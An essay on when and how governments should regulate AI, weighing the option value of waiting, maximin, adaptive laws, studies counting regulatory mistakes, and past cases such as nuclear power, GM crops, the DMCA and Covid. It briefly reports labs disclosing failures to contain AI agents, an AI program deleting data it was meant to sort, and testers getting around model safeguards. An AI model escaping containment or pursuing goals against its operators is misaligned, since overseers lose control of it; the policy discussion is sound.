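Rinehart (2025), in *The Value of Waiting*, an article published by the American Enterprise Institute, argues for restraint using an idea from finance. A company with the right, but no duty, to build a factory can wait to see whether customers appear. That right is valuable because it lets the company avoid a bad investment. Rinehart argues that governments have a similar option to regulate, and that they will know more if they decide later.

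He adds that existing law would still apply to AI while governments waited. The US government already has more than 500 regulations, standards and other documents relevant to AI, as well as powers to protect consumers and recall products.

This example uses invented numbers to show when waiting is better than regulating early. A severe risk has a 20% chance of being real and would do 100 units of harm if it is. A rule would cost 10 units and prevent 80% of that harm.

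If the government acts now, the rule imposes a loss of 10 units whether or not the risk is real. A 20% chance of 20 units of harm that the rule does not prevent adds 4, so the expected loss is 14.

If the government waits, it pays nothing if the risk turns out not to be real. If the risk is real and the rule arrives in time, the cost is 10 for the rule plus 20 for the remaining harm, or 30. If the harm arrives first, the cost is 100. The expected cost of waiting is therefore:

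0.2 × [q × 100 + (1 − q) × 30] = 6 + 14q

Here q is the chance that a real harm arrives before the rule. Waiting is clearly better than acting now when q is 10%, where the expected loss from waiting is 7.4, and clearly worse when q is 90%, where that loss is 18.6. The two choices are equally good when q is about 57%.

Three changes to the example show why people who agree about the risk may still disagree about waiting. In the first, an early rule is badly drafted and hard to repeal, so it costs 15, while a rule written later still costs 10. In the second, the government can repeal an early rule halfway through its life if the risk proves not to be real, which saves half the cost. In the third, society never recovers from the harm, so the harm costs 1,000.

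| Example | Acting now | Waiting, if q is 10% | Waiting, if q is 90% | Acting now is better if q is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14 | 7.4 | 18.6 | 57% |
| Early rule is hard to repeal | 19 | 7.4 | 18.6 | 93% |
| Unneeded rule ends halfway | 10 | 7.4 | 18.6 | 29% |
| Harm is permanent | 50 | 57.8 | 184.2 | 5% |

If a bad early rule did 20 units of damage, the government should wait even if a real harm were certain to arrive first. Regulating early is much more attractive if the rule is easy to repeal. If the harm would be permanent, even a small chance of regulating too late is unacceptable.

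The example favours waiting by assuming that the government finds out whether the risk is real and then acts on what it has learned. If the government learned nothing while it waited, it would face the same choice later with less time. The pacing problem and ossification both suggest that q could be high for AI, which favours starting early, but ossification also makes a bad early rule more harmful, which is a reason to wait.

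### When uncertainty favours acting

The legal scholar Matthew Tokson thinks uncertainty about a catastrophe is a reason to regulate. In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), he replies to Narayanan and Kapoor, who argued on their blog that the probability of extinction from AI was too uncertain to guide policy. He points out that governments have acted on climate change and pandemics without precise probabilities.

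When a catastrophic risk is more than trivial, he recommends maximin, which means choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. In the original example, the worst outcome is 30 for acting now and 100 for waiting, so the maximin choice is to act now.

That maximin reasoning doesn't use the 20% probability, which is useful if nobody can estimate it. But it would give the same answer if the probability were one in a million. Tokson avoids this problem by requiring the risk to be more than trivial, so someone still has to estimate it roughly.

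He thinks experts can do so by multiplying three probabilities: that someone builds AI more capable than people, that its goals conflict with human ones, and that it then wipes people out. For the first, they could look at AI's progress in games such as chess and Go; for the second, at existing failures, such as a program that was supposed to sort data quickly and deleted it instead; and for the third, at the species humans have driven extinct.

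The result is very sensitive to each guess. Putting each probability at 50% gives 12.5%, and putting each at 20% gives 0.8%, though both results might count as more than trivial when the harm is extinction.

Winter and Bullock (2026) note in *Radical Optionality* that powerful AI might prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war. If so, the worst outcome of a rule that delayed AI could also be catastrophic, and maximin would no longer clearly favour the rule.

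Rinehart answers people who fear existential risk by saying that detection matters more than prevention. This makes sense if smaller failures come first and governments can respond in time, but little sense if the first failure is irreversible.

By late August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute had all disclosed serious failures to contain AI agents, according to LawAI (2026). None was a catastrophe, which fits Rinehart's view that there would be smaller failures to detect. People who wanted to wait for evidence in 2025 now have to decide whether this is enough and, if it isn't, what would be, because without an answer, waiting for evidence becomes a policy of never regulating.

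### Preparing to regulate later

Winter and Bullock propose a middle course. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now while building the ability to regulate well if it becomes necessary. They call this radical optionality, and the case for it has four assumptions:

- AI might transform society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and it might do so within ten years.
- Nobody knows what such AI will be able to do or how best to govern it.
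- Because it would have military uses, governments will eventually have to oversee it.
- Building the capacity to do that takes years.

If the last assumption is right, a government that waits for certainty before hiring anyone will be late. Winter and Bullock therefore recommend recruiting experts, testing frontier models, protecting whistleblowers and requiring developers to report risks and incidents. They also suggest rules that take effect only when a specified event occurs, such as a model reaching a dangerous level of ability. To write such a rule, legislators would have to say in advance what evidence they are waiting for.

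In the original example, preparation works by lowering q, the chance that a real harm would arrive before the rule. If q were 70%, waiting would cost 15.8, slightly more than acting now. If the government could cut q to 30% by spending 1 on engineers and incident reports, waiting would cost 11.2, including that spending, and would be the best choice.

Winter and Bullock argue that this would barely burden companies. They describe a reporting rule proposed under President Biden as requiring about five companies to send an email every few months. That leaves out the work of preparing the email's contents, but the rule would have required mostly information that a careful developer would already have, such as the results of its safety tests.

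Winter and Bullock are less convincing about public money. They want governments to spend "an almost unlimited amount" on preparation, and argue that even a 5% chance of some benefit would justify it. That depends on how large the benefit is and what else the money could do. Still, current spending is far below that level. The UK gives its AI Security Institute roughly ten times as much as the US gives its counterpart, and Winter and Bullock think even the UK spends far too little.

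Officials with new powers may look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock reply that gathering information and hiring experts are hard to abuse, and that elected politicians should supervise the agencies. They don't propose broader emergency powers because they worry that governments could use AI rules to punish opponents. But a well-staffed agency could still spend its time on a lesser risk.

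Keeping options open is also a reason to oppose some forms of deregulation. The proposed moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate dropped by 99 votes to 1, would not have replaced those laws with federal rules. Winter and Bullock opposed it because Congress would have given up options before anyone knew which state laws were harmful. On this reasoning, a decade-long ban on regulation is an early commitment that may be as hard to reverse as a bad rule.

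### Do adaptive rules stay current?

Dickinson and Frazier describe three ways to make a statute less rigid. A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless legislators renew it. A sunrise clause delays a law until some condition is met, such as the regulator having enough experts to enforce it. A retrospective review requires someone to check whether the law has worked, using measures chosen in advance. Legislators can also delegate standards to an agency, so that updating a technical definition doesn't require a new law.

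California's SB 1047, a catastrophic-risk bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, shows why delegation might help. The bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run for its base model. Winter and Bullock conclude that the bill's threshold would have been more or less obsolete. That is probably too strong, because the threshold could still have covered more expensive models, and a final training run is only part of what a model costs. But the bill would not have covered an important model, and correcting the threshold would have required another bill.

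Earlier versions of SB 1047 had a definition that was easier to update. Winter and Bullock think legislators probably added the fixed sum to reassure start-ups that the bill would never cover them. The fixed sum made the bill likely to go out of date, but it may also have helped it pass.

The EU's AI Act is more flexible but has still run into trouble. Officials can amend its annexes, and the EU's AI Office does much of the work of deciding which general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". The Act itself, though, attaches these duties to models instead of the companies that make them, and officials can't change that choice as easily as they can update the details. It is often unclear whether a company that modifies a model has created a new one with its own duties.

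Delegation also raises the problem of ossification. Winter and Bullock say agencies can update definitions faster than legislatures can, while Dickinson says agencies have become very slow at changing rules. Both could be right, since a slow agency may still be faster than Congress, which passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. But if an agency takes three years to revise a definition, delegation is only a modest improvement for a technology that changes every few months.

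Some rules are easy to abolish for the same reason they are easy to update. The reporting rule proposed under President Biden rested on an executive order and emergency production powers, so it did not need a new statute. After President Trump revoked the order, the government abandoned the rule before it took effect.

Sunset clauses have a similar weakness. They make it easier to get rid of a bad law, but a legislature that passes few bills may also fail to renew a good one. Companies that dislike the law would only have to block its renewal. A sunrise clause could fail in the same way if it delayed a law until experts were in place and the legislature never paid for them.

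Dickinson and Frazier doubt that American legislators will adopt these devices often, because voters reward visible action more than patient revision. They give reasons to think adaptive laws would work better, but no track record showing that they do. The AI examples are too few and too recent to provide one. SB 1047 never became law, and the reporting rule never took effect.

Incident reporting may be the most useful first step because the other devices depend on the information it provides. Legislators deciding whether to renew a law need to know whether accidents have become rarer, and an agency revising a definition needs to know which models caused them. Reports would also help someone like Rinehart, who wants to wait until the problem is clear, because a government can't learn from failures that companies don't disclose.

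## Studies that count regulatory mistakes

The arguments so far explain how governments could misdirect their rules, but not how often they do. Some researchers have tried to measure this by examining many rules at once, mostly about health and the environment. Their results differ widely, partly because the researchers define "mistake" differently.

### The price of a year of life

*Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (1995), by Tammy Tengs, John Graham and colleagues, compares 587 ways of preventing early death in the United States, from vaccinations to controls on toxic chemicals. For each one, the researchers divided published estimates of its net cost by the years of life it would save.

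The median cost was $42,000 per year of life saved. It was $19,000 for medicine, $48,000 for preventing injuries and $2.8 million for controlling toxins. At those medians, the money that buys one year of life through toxin control would buy about 147 through medicine.

Tengs and Graham then asked how many more people the country could save with the same money. Tengs describes this study in a 1997 report for the National Center for Policy Analysis, a think tank. The researchers had national figures for 185 of the interventions, and they asked experts how widely each was used. Together, the interventions cost $21.4 billion a year and saved 592,000 years of life. The researchers then reallocated the money on paper, starting with the intervention that cost least per year of life saved and moving to the next until the money ran out. This would have saved about 1.23 million years of life, and they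 estimated the difference at about 60,000 lives a year.

Screening black newborns for sickle cell anaemia cost $236 per year of life saved, but a fifth of them were not screened. Controlling radioactive emissions from phosphorus plants cost $5.4 million per year of life saved. By these figures, moving $45,000 from the plants to the screening would give the children another 192 years of life in total, while the workers at the plants would lose about three days in total.

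Many people took this as proof that governments target the wrong risks, spending heavily on chemicals that frighten the public and too little on ordinary dangers. The law professor Heinzerling (2002) reports in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform* that Graham told Congress the existing allocation amounted to "statistical murder". Graham also described the public's reaction to such dangers as "a syndrome of paranoia and neglect".

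A high cost per year of life saved doesn't prove that a rule had the wrong target, though, because the medians don't distinguish between a tiny risk and a large risk reduced wastefully. In the second case, the rule would be the wrong instrument.

### Rules that nobody adopted

Heinzerling objected that Tengs and Graham had reallocated money that nobody was spending. She had testified against Graham's nomination to run the White House office that reviews federal regulations, and her article grew out of that testimony, so she was not a neutral critic. But readers can check many of her points against the studies that Tengs and Graham used.

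Of the 185 interventions, 90 were environmental measures that would have been the job of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which had put only 11 of them into effect. The 90 included bans on 31 asbestos products. The EPA never imposed ten of these bans, and a court overturned the other 21. The EPA had never proposed the most expensive intervention in the first study, which was controlling chloroform from paper mills at $99 billion per year of life saved.

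Suppose a study assumes that companies spend $100 million a year obeying a rule that saves ten years of life. Moving that money to a screening programme that saves a year of life for every $10,000 spent would appear to gain 9,990 years. But if the government never adopted the rule, companies aren't spending that money on it, so there is nothing to move and no gain.

Tengs replied that, according to experts the researchers had interviewed, companies might have been taking some of these measures without a rule. She added that the study had assumed that 20 of the 185 interventions were not in use at all. Heinzerling worked out that it must therefore have treated at least 59 unadopted environmental measures as at least partly in use. Heinzerling thought it implausible that companies would adopt such expensive controls voluntarily. Tengs and Graham did not publish their assumption for each measure,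 so outsiders cannot recalculate the total. But Tengs's report for NCPA refers to the "current practice" of banning asbestos in brake blocks, six years after the court overturned the asbestos bans.

The unadopted rules may be evidence against misdirection, because officials were screening out many of the worst ideas. Nine of the ten most expensive interventions in the first study were toxin controls, and no agency adopted any of them. According to Heinzerling, agencies often rejected such measures because the costs seemed greater than the benefits. Agencies did adopt some expensive rules, such as one on benzene in waste that cost $19 million per year of life saved.

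Heinzerling also found that the 60,000 lives had little to do with environmental regulation. More than half of the gain came from medicine, such as doctors advising more patients to stop smoking. Only about 5% came from toxin control, and less than 2% from moving resources within the EPA. Tengs agreed that the work was not about the EPA and complained that critics had misrepresented it.

A separate calculation in the NCPA report is more relevant to governments because it covers only government regulations. The 139 regulations Tengs examined cost $4.11 billion a year and saved 94,000 years of life. Spending the same money on the most cost-effective of them would have saved 211,000. If each life saved adds as many years as in the larger study, the difference is about 11,000 lives a year. That would still be a serious failure, but the 139 regulations presumably include many of the environmental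 measures that the EPA never adopted.

According to Heinzerling, 81 of the list's 90 environmental measures fell under legal provisions that had been defunct for at least a decade when she wrote. Some measures appeared more than once because several analysts had studied them, and the controls on phosphorus plants appeared five times. The first study listed arsenic controls at glass plants at both $2.3 million and $51 million per year of life, a 22-fold disagreement between analysts about the same measure.

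### What the price leaves out

Tengs and Graham counted only the deaths that a measure would prevent. They left out nonfatal illnesses, damage to wildlife, and deaths that nobody had estimated, which for toxic chemicals often meant all deaths except those from cancer. They acknowledged these omissions, which made toxin controls look less useful than they were. Some other measures were also undervalued, such as seat belts, which prevent injuries as well as deaths.

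They also discounted future benefits by 5% a year, so a year of life saved 42 years from now counts as about an eighth of a year. This lowers the estimated benefit of measures against cancer, which often appears decades after exposure. Heinzerling points out that at this rate a billion deaths in 500 years count for less than one death today.

Tengs defended discounting with a known paradox. If future lives counted as much as present ones, a government could always save more lives by investing its money and spending it later, so it would never spend any. Heinzerling replied that the cost of saving lives may rise and that much environmental protection can't wait. Her reply is a good reason not to postpone pollution controls, but it doesn't settle what discount rate a government should use when benefits come long after costs.

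Heinzerling also looked in Tengs's dissertation for the toxin controls that the researchers wanted to expand. The government had already adopted most of the cost-effective ones, and the asbestos and benzene rules it had missed would have saved 24 lives. The one big opportunity was to reduce radon, a natural radioactive gas that collects in homes. Heinzerling thought that turning the EPA from policing polluters to helping people caulk their basements would trivialise environmental law. Someone who expects misdirection could reply that radon is a good example of it, because officials neglected a large risk while they pursued smaller ones.

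### Four false alarms out of 88

In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) looked for rules against dangers that turned out not to exist. Critics of the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should sometimes act before the evidence of harm is conclusive, often say it produces many such rules. The researchers searched the literature and interviewed experts, and found 88 alleged examples, of which they accepted four.

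Hansen and Tickner updated the work for the European Environment Agency in 2013, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. They call a case a regulatory false positive only if officials took measures against a suspected risk and later evidence gives "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the activity did not pose that risk. To judge the evidence, they looked first for reviews by international scientific bodies, then national reviews, then individual studies.

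About a third of the 88 cases turned out to be real risks, and the evidence on another third was still unsettled. Most of the rest fell into three smaller groups.

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Real risk | Acid rain, which damaged some high-altitude forests |
| Evidence still unsettled | Brain tumours from more than ten years of mobile phone use |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | The claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism |
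| Critics considered only part of the risk | Nuclear power, if they ignored radioactive waste |
| Trade-off between two risks | Nitrites in meat, which prevent botulism but can form carcinogens |
| False positive | Warning labels on the sweetener saccharin |

The other three false positives were American officials' reluctance to allow food irradiation, a 1971 decision to plant extra corn in case a crop disease returned, and the 1976 swine flu vaccination programme. The programme began after a new flu strain infected 12 soldiers at an army base and one of them died. President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country and set aside $135 million to produce the vaccine. About 40 million people received it, but the epidemic never came and the programme caused some deaths.

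That was a false positive in hindsight, but it may have been a reasonable decision. The 1957 flu pandemic had killed about 70,000 Americans and cost $7 billion. If the vaccine could have prevented a repeat, a 2% chance of one would have justified spending $135 million, ignoring side effects. One adviser suggested stockpiling the vaccine until the danger was clearer, but the case for waiting depended on how quickly officials could distribute it.

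Hansen and colleagues concluded that worries about false positives are not a reasonable argument against precaution. But four in 88 measures how often critics' examples hold up, not how often regulators make mistakes. Measuring the latter would require a list of all precautionary rules, including those nobody complained about. The 88 cases also include alarms that regulators never acted on. Comparing the four false positives only with the 30 or so real risks gives a rate of about one in eight. If half the unsettled cases involved regulation and eventually proved harmless, the number of false positives would rise to almost 20.

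Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, welcomed Hansen and colleagues' attempt to count false alarms but thought their criteria labelled many uncertain risks as real. According to Cox, they treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as fact. For example, they took the assumption that children swallow contaminated soil as evidence that the danger from dioxin was real. They also treated some reported associations between an exposure and a disease as proof that the exposure caused the disease. Cox argued that such criteria could make even a nonexistent risk look real, which might explain why they found so few false alarms.

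If Cox is right, the researchers required stronger evidence to call a risk absent than to call it real. Requiring the stronger evidence for both would probably move many cases from "real" to "unsettled". The number of proven false alarms might stay at four, but far fewer proven risks would remain to compare them with.

Hansen and Tickner also say that false positives are rare compared with false negatives, where governments ignore a warning that proves right. They don't have a comparable count of false negatives. An earlier volume in the same series covered only false negatives. Its editors asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution and received none they considered suitable.

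These findings conflict less with Tengs and Graham's than they seem to. A rule that costs $5 million per year of life saved may be a poor use of money even if the risk it reduces is real and the rule therefore isn't a false positive. Acid rain, for example, was a real risk but a smaller one than people feared. A 1996 federal assessment found damage in some sensitive forests but no known harm in most. Governments could therefore regulate very few imaginary risks and still spend too much on minor ones.

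### Predicted and actual costs

Tengs and Graham relied largely on predictions of what rules would cost. *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared such predictions for 28 rules with later studies of what happened. Regulators had overestimated the total cost of 14 rules and underestimated the cost of three.

Regulation looks cheaper than officials expect partly because some rules achieved less than planned. Suppose officials expect 100 factories to spend $200,000 each on pollution controls, for a total of $20 million. If half of them ignore the rule, the total is only $10 million, but the factories that comply still spend what officials expected, and the public gets half the benefit. Something like this happened with a 1976 rule on coke ovens, where industry spent much less than predicted mainly because many plants did not fully comply.

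For rules by the EPA and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the researchers found that predictions of the cost per unit of pollution were often accurate, and that overestimates were about as common as underestimates. But regulators consistently overestimated unit costs for rules that used economic incentives, such as tradable pollution permits. These rules let companies choose how to comply, and some found methods that officials had not foreseen.

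*On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999), an earlier version covering 25 rules, gives an extreme example of adaptation. Before limiting hexachlorobenzene, a toxic chemical, American officials estimated that farmers would have to destroy at least 17,000 cattle. The farmers found ways to reduce the problem and destroyed three.

Such comparisons are still scarce. *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021) draws on studies of 13 significant EPA regulations. Most of these studies examined how companies complied, but only some had information on particular parts of the unit cost.

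Predictions of benefits have also been unreliable. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes a review of past environmental rules by the research group Resources for the Future. Of 22 rules or requirements, regulators had overestimated the benefits of ten by at least 25%, were roughly right about six and underestimated six. Cato concludes that regulators "generally bungle their estimates". But a rule can still be worth having when the estimate was wrong. If officials expect benefits worth five times the cost and get half of that, the benefits are still two and a half times the cost.

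### Counting mistakes in AI policy

Tengs and Graham could include a measure only if someone had estimated its costs and the years of life it would save. For the risk of an AI catastrophe, nobody has mortality data to use. Suppose a rule costs $100 million a year and reduces by a tenth the chance of an event that would kill 10 million people, each of whom would otherwise have lived another 40 years. The cost per year of life, without discounting, depends almost entirely on a guess:

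| Chance of the event each year, without the rule | Expected years of life saved each year | Cost per year of life |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 40,000 | $2,500 |
| 1 in 1 million | 40 | $2.5 million |

The same rule could be cheaper than the median medical intervention or about as expensive as the median toxin control. Discounting matters much less than this guess if the danger is near. At 5% a year, 10 million deaths ten years from now count as about 6 million today. But discounting matters a great deal to people who care mainly about future generations.

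The method also works poorly for many present harms. New York City's hiring law would save no measurable years of life even if it ended discrimination by hiring software, so it would look like a complete waste. The method would work better for self-driving cars, because officials can count their crashes.

Hansen and Tickner's definition does not require a death toll, but under it most rules about catastrophic AI risk could not be classified for a long time, because years without a catastrophe would not show that there had been no danger. Counting these rules as successes would be the mistake Cox described, and counting them as false alarms would mean treating a lack of evidence of harm as evidence of safety.

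Anyone counting AI rules could also repeat the mistake Heinzerling found, by including proposals that aren't law. American state lawmakers enacted only a small share of the AI bills they introduced in 2025. A critic who collected the worst of those bills would mostly be describing proposals that legislatures had rejected or not yet passed, which impose no compliance costs.

The track record of cost predictions is a reason to be careful with claims about what AI rules will cost, especially if companies can choose how to comply. It is also a reason to check compliance before calling a rule cheap. New York's hiring law probably cost employers very little in its first months, but few of the employers the student investigators checked had posted an audit.

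## What past technologies show

People who argue about AI regulation usually cite one technology that they think governments handled badly or well. They seldom cite tallies covering many rules. Pessimists tend to choose nuclear power, genetically modified crops, digital copyright or the early response to Covid-19. Optimists prefer aviation and the ozone layer, and both sides cite medicines.

### Nuclear power in the United States

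AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* cites American nuclear power as a precedent for regulation that stops one technology while the rest of society keeps progressing. Officials feared that a reactor core would melt and release radioactive material, so they licensed each plant, told companies in growing detail how to design and build it, and inspected the work.

Nuclear plants begun in the late 1960s cost $1,000 or less per kilowatt of capacity in 2010 dollars, according to the Institute for Progress's *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023). Plants begun ten years later cost about nine times as much. People disagree about how much of this increase regulation caused, but few dispute that it happened.

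Institute for Progress cites a 1980 study that attributed a 176% rise in the cost of a nuclear plant between the late 1960s and the mid-1970s to new regulation. It also cites *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) for the claim that regulation caused at least 30% of the increase from 1976 to 1988. But the paper's estimate of about 30% covers only the containment building, the steel and concrete shell around the reactor, from 1976 to 2017. It is the share of that building's cost increase attributed to safety-related interference on site, such as inspections that interrupted work. Direct spending on the building was just 3–4% of a plant's cost in 1976 and 1987. The share for a whole plant could be lower, or higher because the paper counted redesigns separately and some of those also had safety goals.

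Regulation was not the only problem. In a survey of workers at six plants, 27% of unproductive time came from missing tools and materials, which had little to do with safety rules. *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”* (Koomey, Hultman and Grubler, 2016) notes that 40% of American cancellations came before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, after which regulators tightened the rules.

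Comparing countries might help isolate the effect of American rules. The Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* summarises a study of 349 reactors in seven countries. The study found that costs rose much faster in the United States than elsewhere and fell in South Korea. Koomey and colleagues reply that costs rose in almost every country from the 1970s onwards, and that the Korean figures come from the country's nuclear utility and have not been independently audited.

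They also object that the study leaves out interest. If a company spends $5 billion on a plant evenly over five years and pays 8% interest, the plant will have cost about $6.1 billion when it opens. If the same spending takes 12 years, the total is about $8.2 billion. Leaving out interest makes nuclear power look cheaper than it was, but it also hides much of what regulatory delay cost.

The best-supported complaint is that officials kept changing the rules while companies were building. The number of federal guides on acceptable design and construction grew from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978, and companies sometimes had to tear out finished work. The political scientist Roger Pielke considers such changes the largest cause of rising costs, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Growing cost of U.S. nuclear construction is triggered by policy decisions* (2026). Some of the new rules were sensible, though,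 since designers had not considered earthquakes until a company proposed a nuclear plant near the San Andreas fault.

A rule against building nuclear reactors prevents reactor accidents, but whether it was misdirected depends largely on what people built instead. Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson estimated in 2007 that air pollution from European coal power killed about 25 people per terawatt-hour of electricity. A one-gigawatt reactor running 90% of the time produces about 7.9 terawatt-hours a year, so replacing it with coal plants with that death rate would kill nearly 200 people a year. Lang (2017) concludes in *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates* that the world lost substantial benefits when nuclear construction stalled.

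Software is easier to change than a partly built nuclear plant, so changing a rule halfway through a project would probably do less damage in AI than in nuclear power. But officials trying to prevent an AI catastrophe would have to learn in much the same way as nuclear regulators did. Reactor accidents were rare, so those regulators imagined ways a plant might fail and required several layers of protection against each.

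### Genetically modified crops in Europe

European governments feared that genetically modified crops would contain new toxins or allergens, or would spread their genes to wild plants. A 2001 EU directive requires a risk assessment and official permission before anyone grows such a crop. These requirements depend on the technique used to make the crop, and breeders who cause random mutations with chemicals or radiation are exempt.

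In 2018, the EU's highest court ruled that the exemption did not cover newer techniques such as gene editing. Suppose two companies produce wheat with the same mutation. If one used gene editing and the other bombarded seeds with radiation until the mutation appeared, only the first would need permission, even if the second company's wheat had hundreds of other mutations that nobody had looked for.

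European farmers grow only one GM crop commercially, an insect-resistant maize grown mostly in Spain, although Europe imports large amounts of GM soy for animal feed. Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim combined 147 studies in 2014 and found that GM crops raised yields by 22% on average and cut pesticide use by 37%. The gains were larger in developing countries, so Europe probably lost less by growing so few GM crops than those averages suggest. In 2016, the US National Academies of Sciences found no good evidence that the GM foods on the market were less safe to eat than conventional ones.

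That makes the directive look like the wrong way to protect health. Its defenders can reply that many Europeans also wanted a say in how companies produce their food, or disliked farming that depends on a few seed companies and their weedkillers. If that was the aim, the directive achieved much of it. There was also less safety evidence when the EU wrote its first rules in 1990. But the rules were slow to change once the evidence was available, and the European Commission did not propose exempting many gene-edited plants until 2023.

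A compute threshold resembles the directive because both depend on how a product was made. But the EU had a better alternative for crops, because a laboratory can compare a new plant's toxins and nutrients with those of an ordinary plant, whatever technique the breeder used. Wang and colleagues argue that the many uses of a general-purpose model have little in common except technical features such as the model's size, which leads to rules "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". A crude trigger is therefore easier to justify for AI models than for crops.

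### The ban on breaking digital locks

The US Congress passed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act in 1998 because film and music companies feared that people would make perfect copies of their products and share them online. Section 1201 of the act bans bypassing the software locks that control access to copyrighted work. The ban can apply even if what a person does afterwards is legal.

Security researchers have to try to break protections to find out whether they work. In 2001, a team led by the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten defeated several methods of protecting music and planned to present the results at a conference. The team withdrew its paper after the recording industry warned of legal action in a letter, but presented it at another conference a few months later. The same year, federal agents arrested a Russian programmer, Dmitry Sklyarov, who had just given a talk in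 Las Vegas about weaknesses in electronic books. Prosecutors later dropped the charges against him, and a jury acquitted his employer.

Nobody has a good measure of how much research the law prevented, since researchers who avoid a subject rarely announce it. Defenders of section 1201 can point out that it has always had exceptions for encryption research and security testing, and that prosecutors have seldom pursued researchers. Critics consider the exceptions too narrow to rely on. In 2015, 17 years after the law passed, the government approved a broader exemption for good-faith security research, which it has to renew every three years.

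The law's effect on piracy is also unclear. American revenue from recorded music fell by about half between 1999 and 2015, but it might have fallen further without the ban. Another part of the act, section 512, protects websites from liability for their users' copyright violations if they remove the material when the copyright owner complains. Many people credit it with making sites such as YouTube possible, but critics who treat the whole act as a failure tend to overlook it.

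AI safety testing resembles this case unusually closely, because outsiders who test a closed model often have to get around its safeguards. In 2024, researchers asked for an exemption from section 1201 for this work. The US Copyright Office recommended against it, mainly because it thought companies' power to suspend accounts, rather than section 1201, was holding researchers back. Even if that is right, legislators writing rules against the misuse of AI models could easily repeat the mistake of 1998 by banning a method that both attackers and safety researchers use.

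### Covid-19 tests and vaccines

In February 2020, the US government had to weigh the danger that laboratories would use inaccurate tests for the new coronavirus against the danger that the virus would spread undetected. Its rules addressed the first danger. After officials declared an emergency, hospital laboratories that could normally have used their own tests had to get authorisation from the FDA first. The main authorised test, which came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, turned out to be faulty.

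The FDA relaxed the requirement on 29 February. By early March, South Korea had tested well over 100,000 people, while the United States had tested only a few thousand. This is a fairly clear case of a government acting on a lesser risk while neglecting a greater one. It is harder to say how many people died because of the delay. South Korea also traced infected people's contacts aggressively and had learned from an outbreak of another coronavirus in 2015, so more tests alone might not have contained the virus in the United States.

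The same government did much better with vaccines. It ordered hundreds of millions of doses and paid several companies to start manufacturing before they knew whether their vaccines worked. It still insisted on large trials, and Pfizer's had about 44,000 participants. The FDA authorised that vaccine on 11 December 2020, 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence.

Estimates of how many lives Covid vaccines saved vary widely. Oliver Watson and colleagues calculated in 2022 that the vaccines had prevented 14.4 million deaths worldwide in their first year of use. John Ioannidis and colleagues put the number at about 2.5 million through 2024. Even the lower figure would make the vaccines one of the most successful responses to a new danger in recent history. Some economists think governments could have saved more lives by deliberately infecting volunteers to test vaccines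 sooner.

General incompetence can't explain the failure, because the same agency was involved in both episodes. In February, laboratories were waiting for permission. With the vaccines, the government also used its money to remove the companies' main reason for waiting. Governments could similarly pay for defences against AI misuse, for example by funding repairs to vulnerable software. But a government preparing for unexpected AI abilities would have to guess what to buy, whereas vaccine makers knew which virus they were fighting.

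### Medicines after thalidomide

American drug law developed through a series of scandals. The first major federal drug law, passed in 1906, gave officials no power to review drugs before companies sold them, as Roots of Progress' *Who regulates the regulators?* explains. After a toxic syrup killed more than 100 people in 1937, Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe.

Thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women took for nausea, caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies worldwide. Few of them were American, because Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept asking the manufacturer for better evidence of safety. Congress responded in 1962 by requiring companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe.

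This was an odd response, since thalidomide was an effective sedative and the existing safety law had already kept it off the American market. But the 1962 law also fixed a weakness the episode had exposed. Until then, a company could start selling a new drug if the FDA didn't object by a deadline, so Kelsey had to keep finding reasons to extend it. The new law made companies wait for approval.

The economist Sam Peltzman published the best-known criticism of the law in 1973. He found that companies introduced about 42 new drugs a year from 1951 to 1962, but only about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. He attributed nearly all of the drop to the law and concluded that patients lost more by going without new drugs than they gained by avoiding useless ones. He compared the net loss to a 5–10% tax on all of patients' spending on medicines.

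Other economists questioned how much of the decline the law caused. The number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962, and it also fell in other countries. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain, which had looser rules in the 1960s. The number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. If the American figure would have fallen as much as Britain's without the law, the law cut it by about half, a large effect but much smaller than the full decline.

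Peltzman also found little sign that many ineffective drugs had been on sale before 1962. But when the FDA reviewed more than 3,400 products introduced between 1938 and 1962, it judged about 30% of them ineffective. Ineffective drugs can also do harm. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) includes the case of DES, a synthetic hormone that doctors prescribed for decades to prevent miscarriages. It did not prevent them, and it caused cancer in some of the daughters of women who took it.

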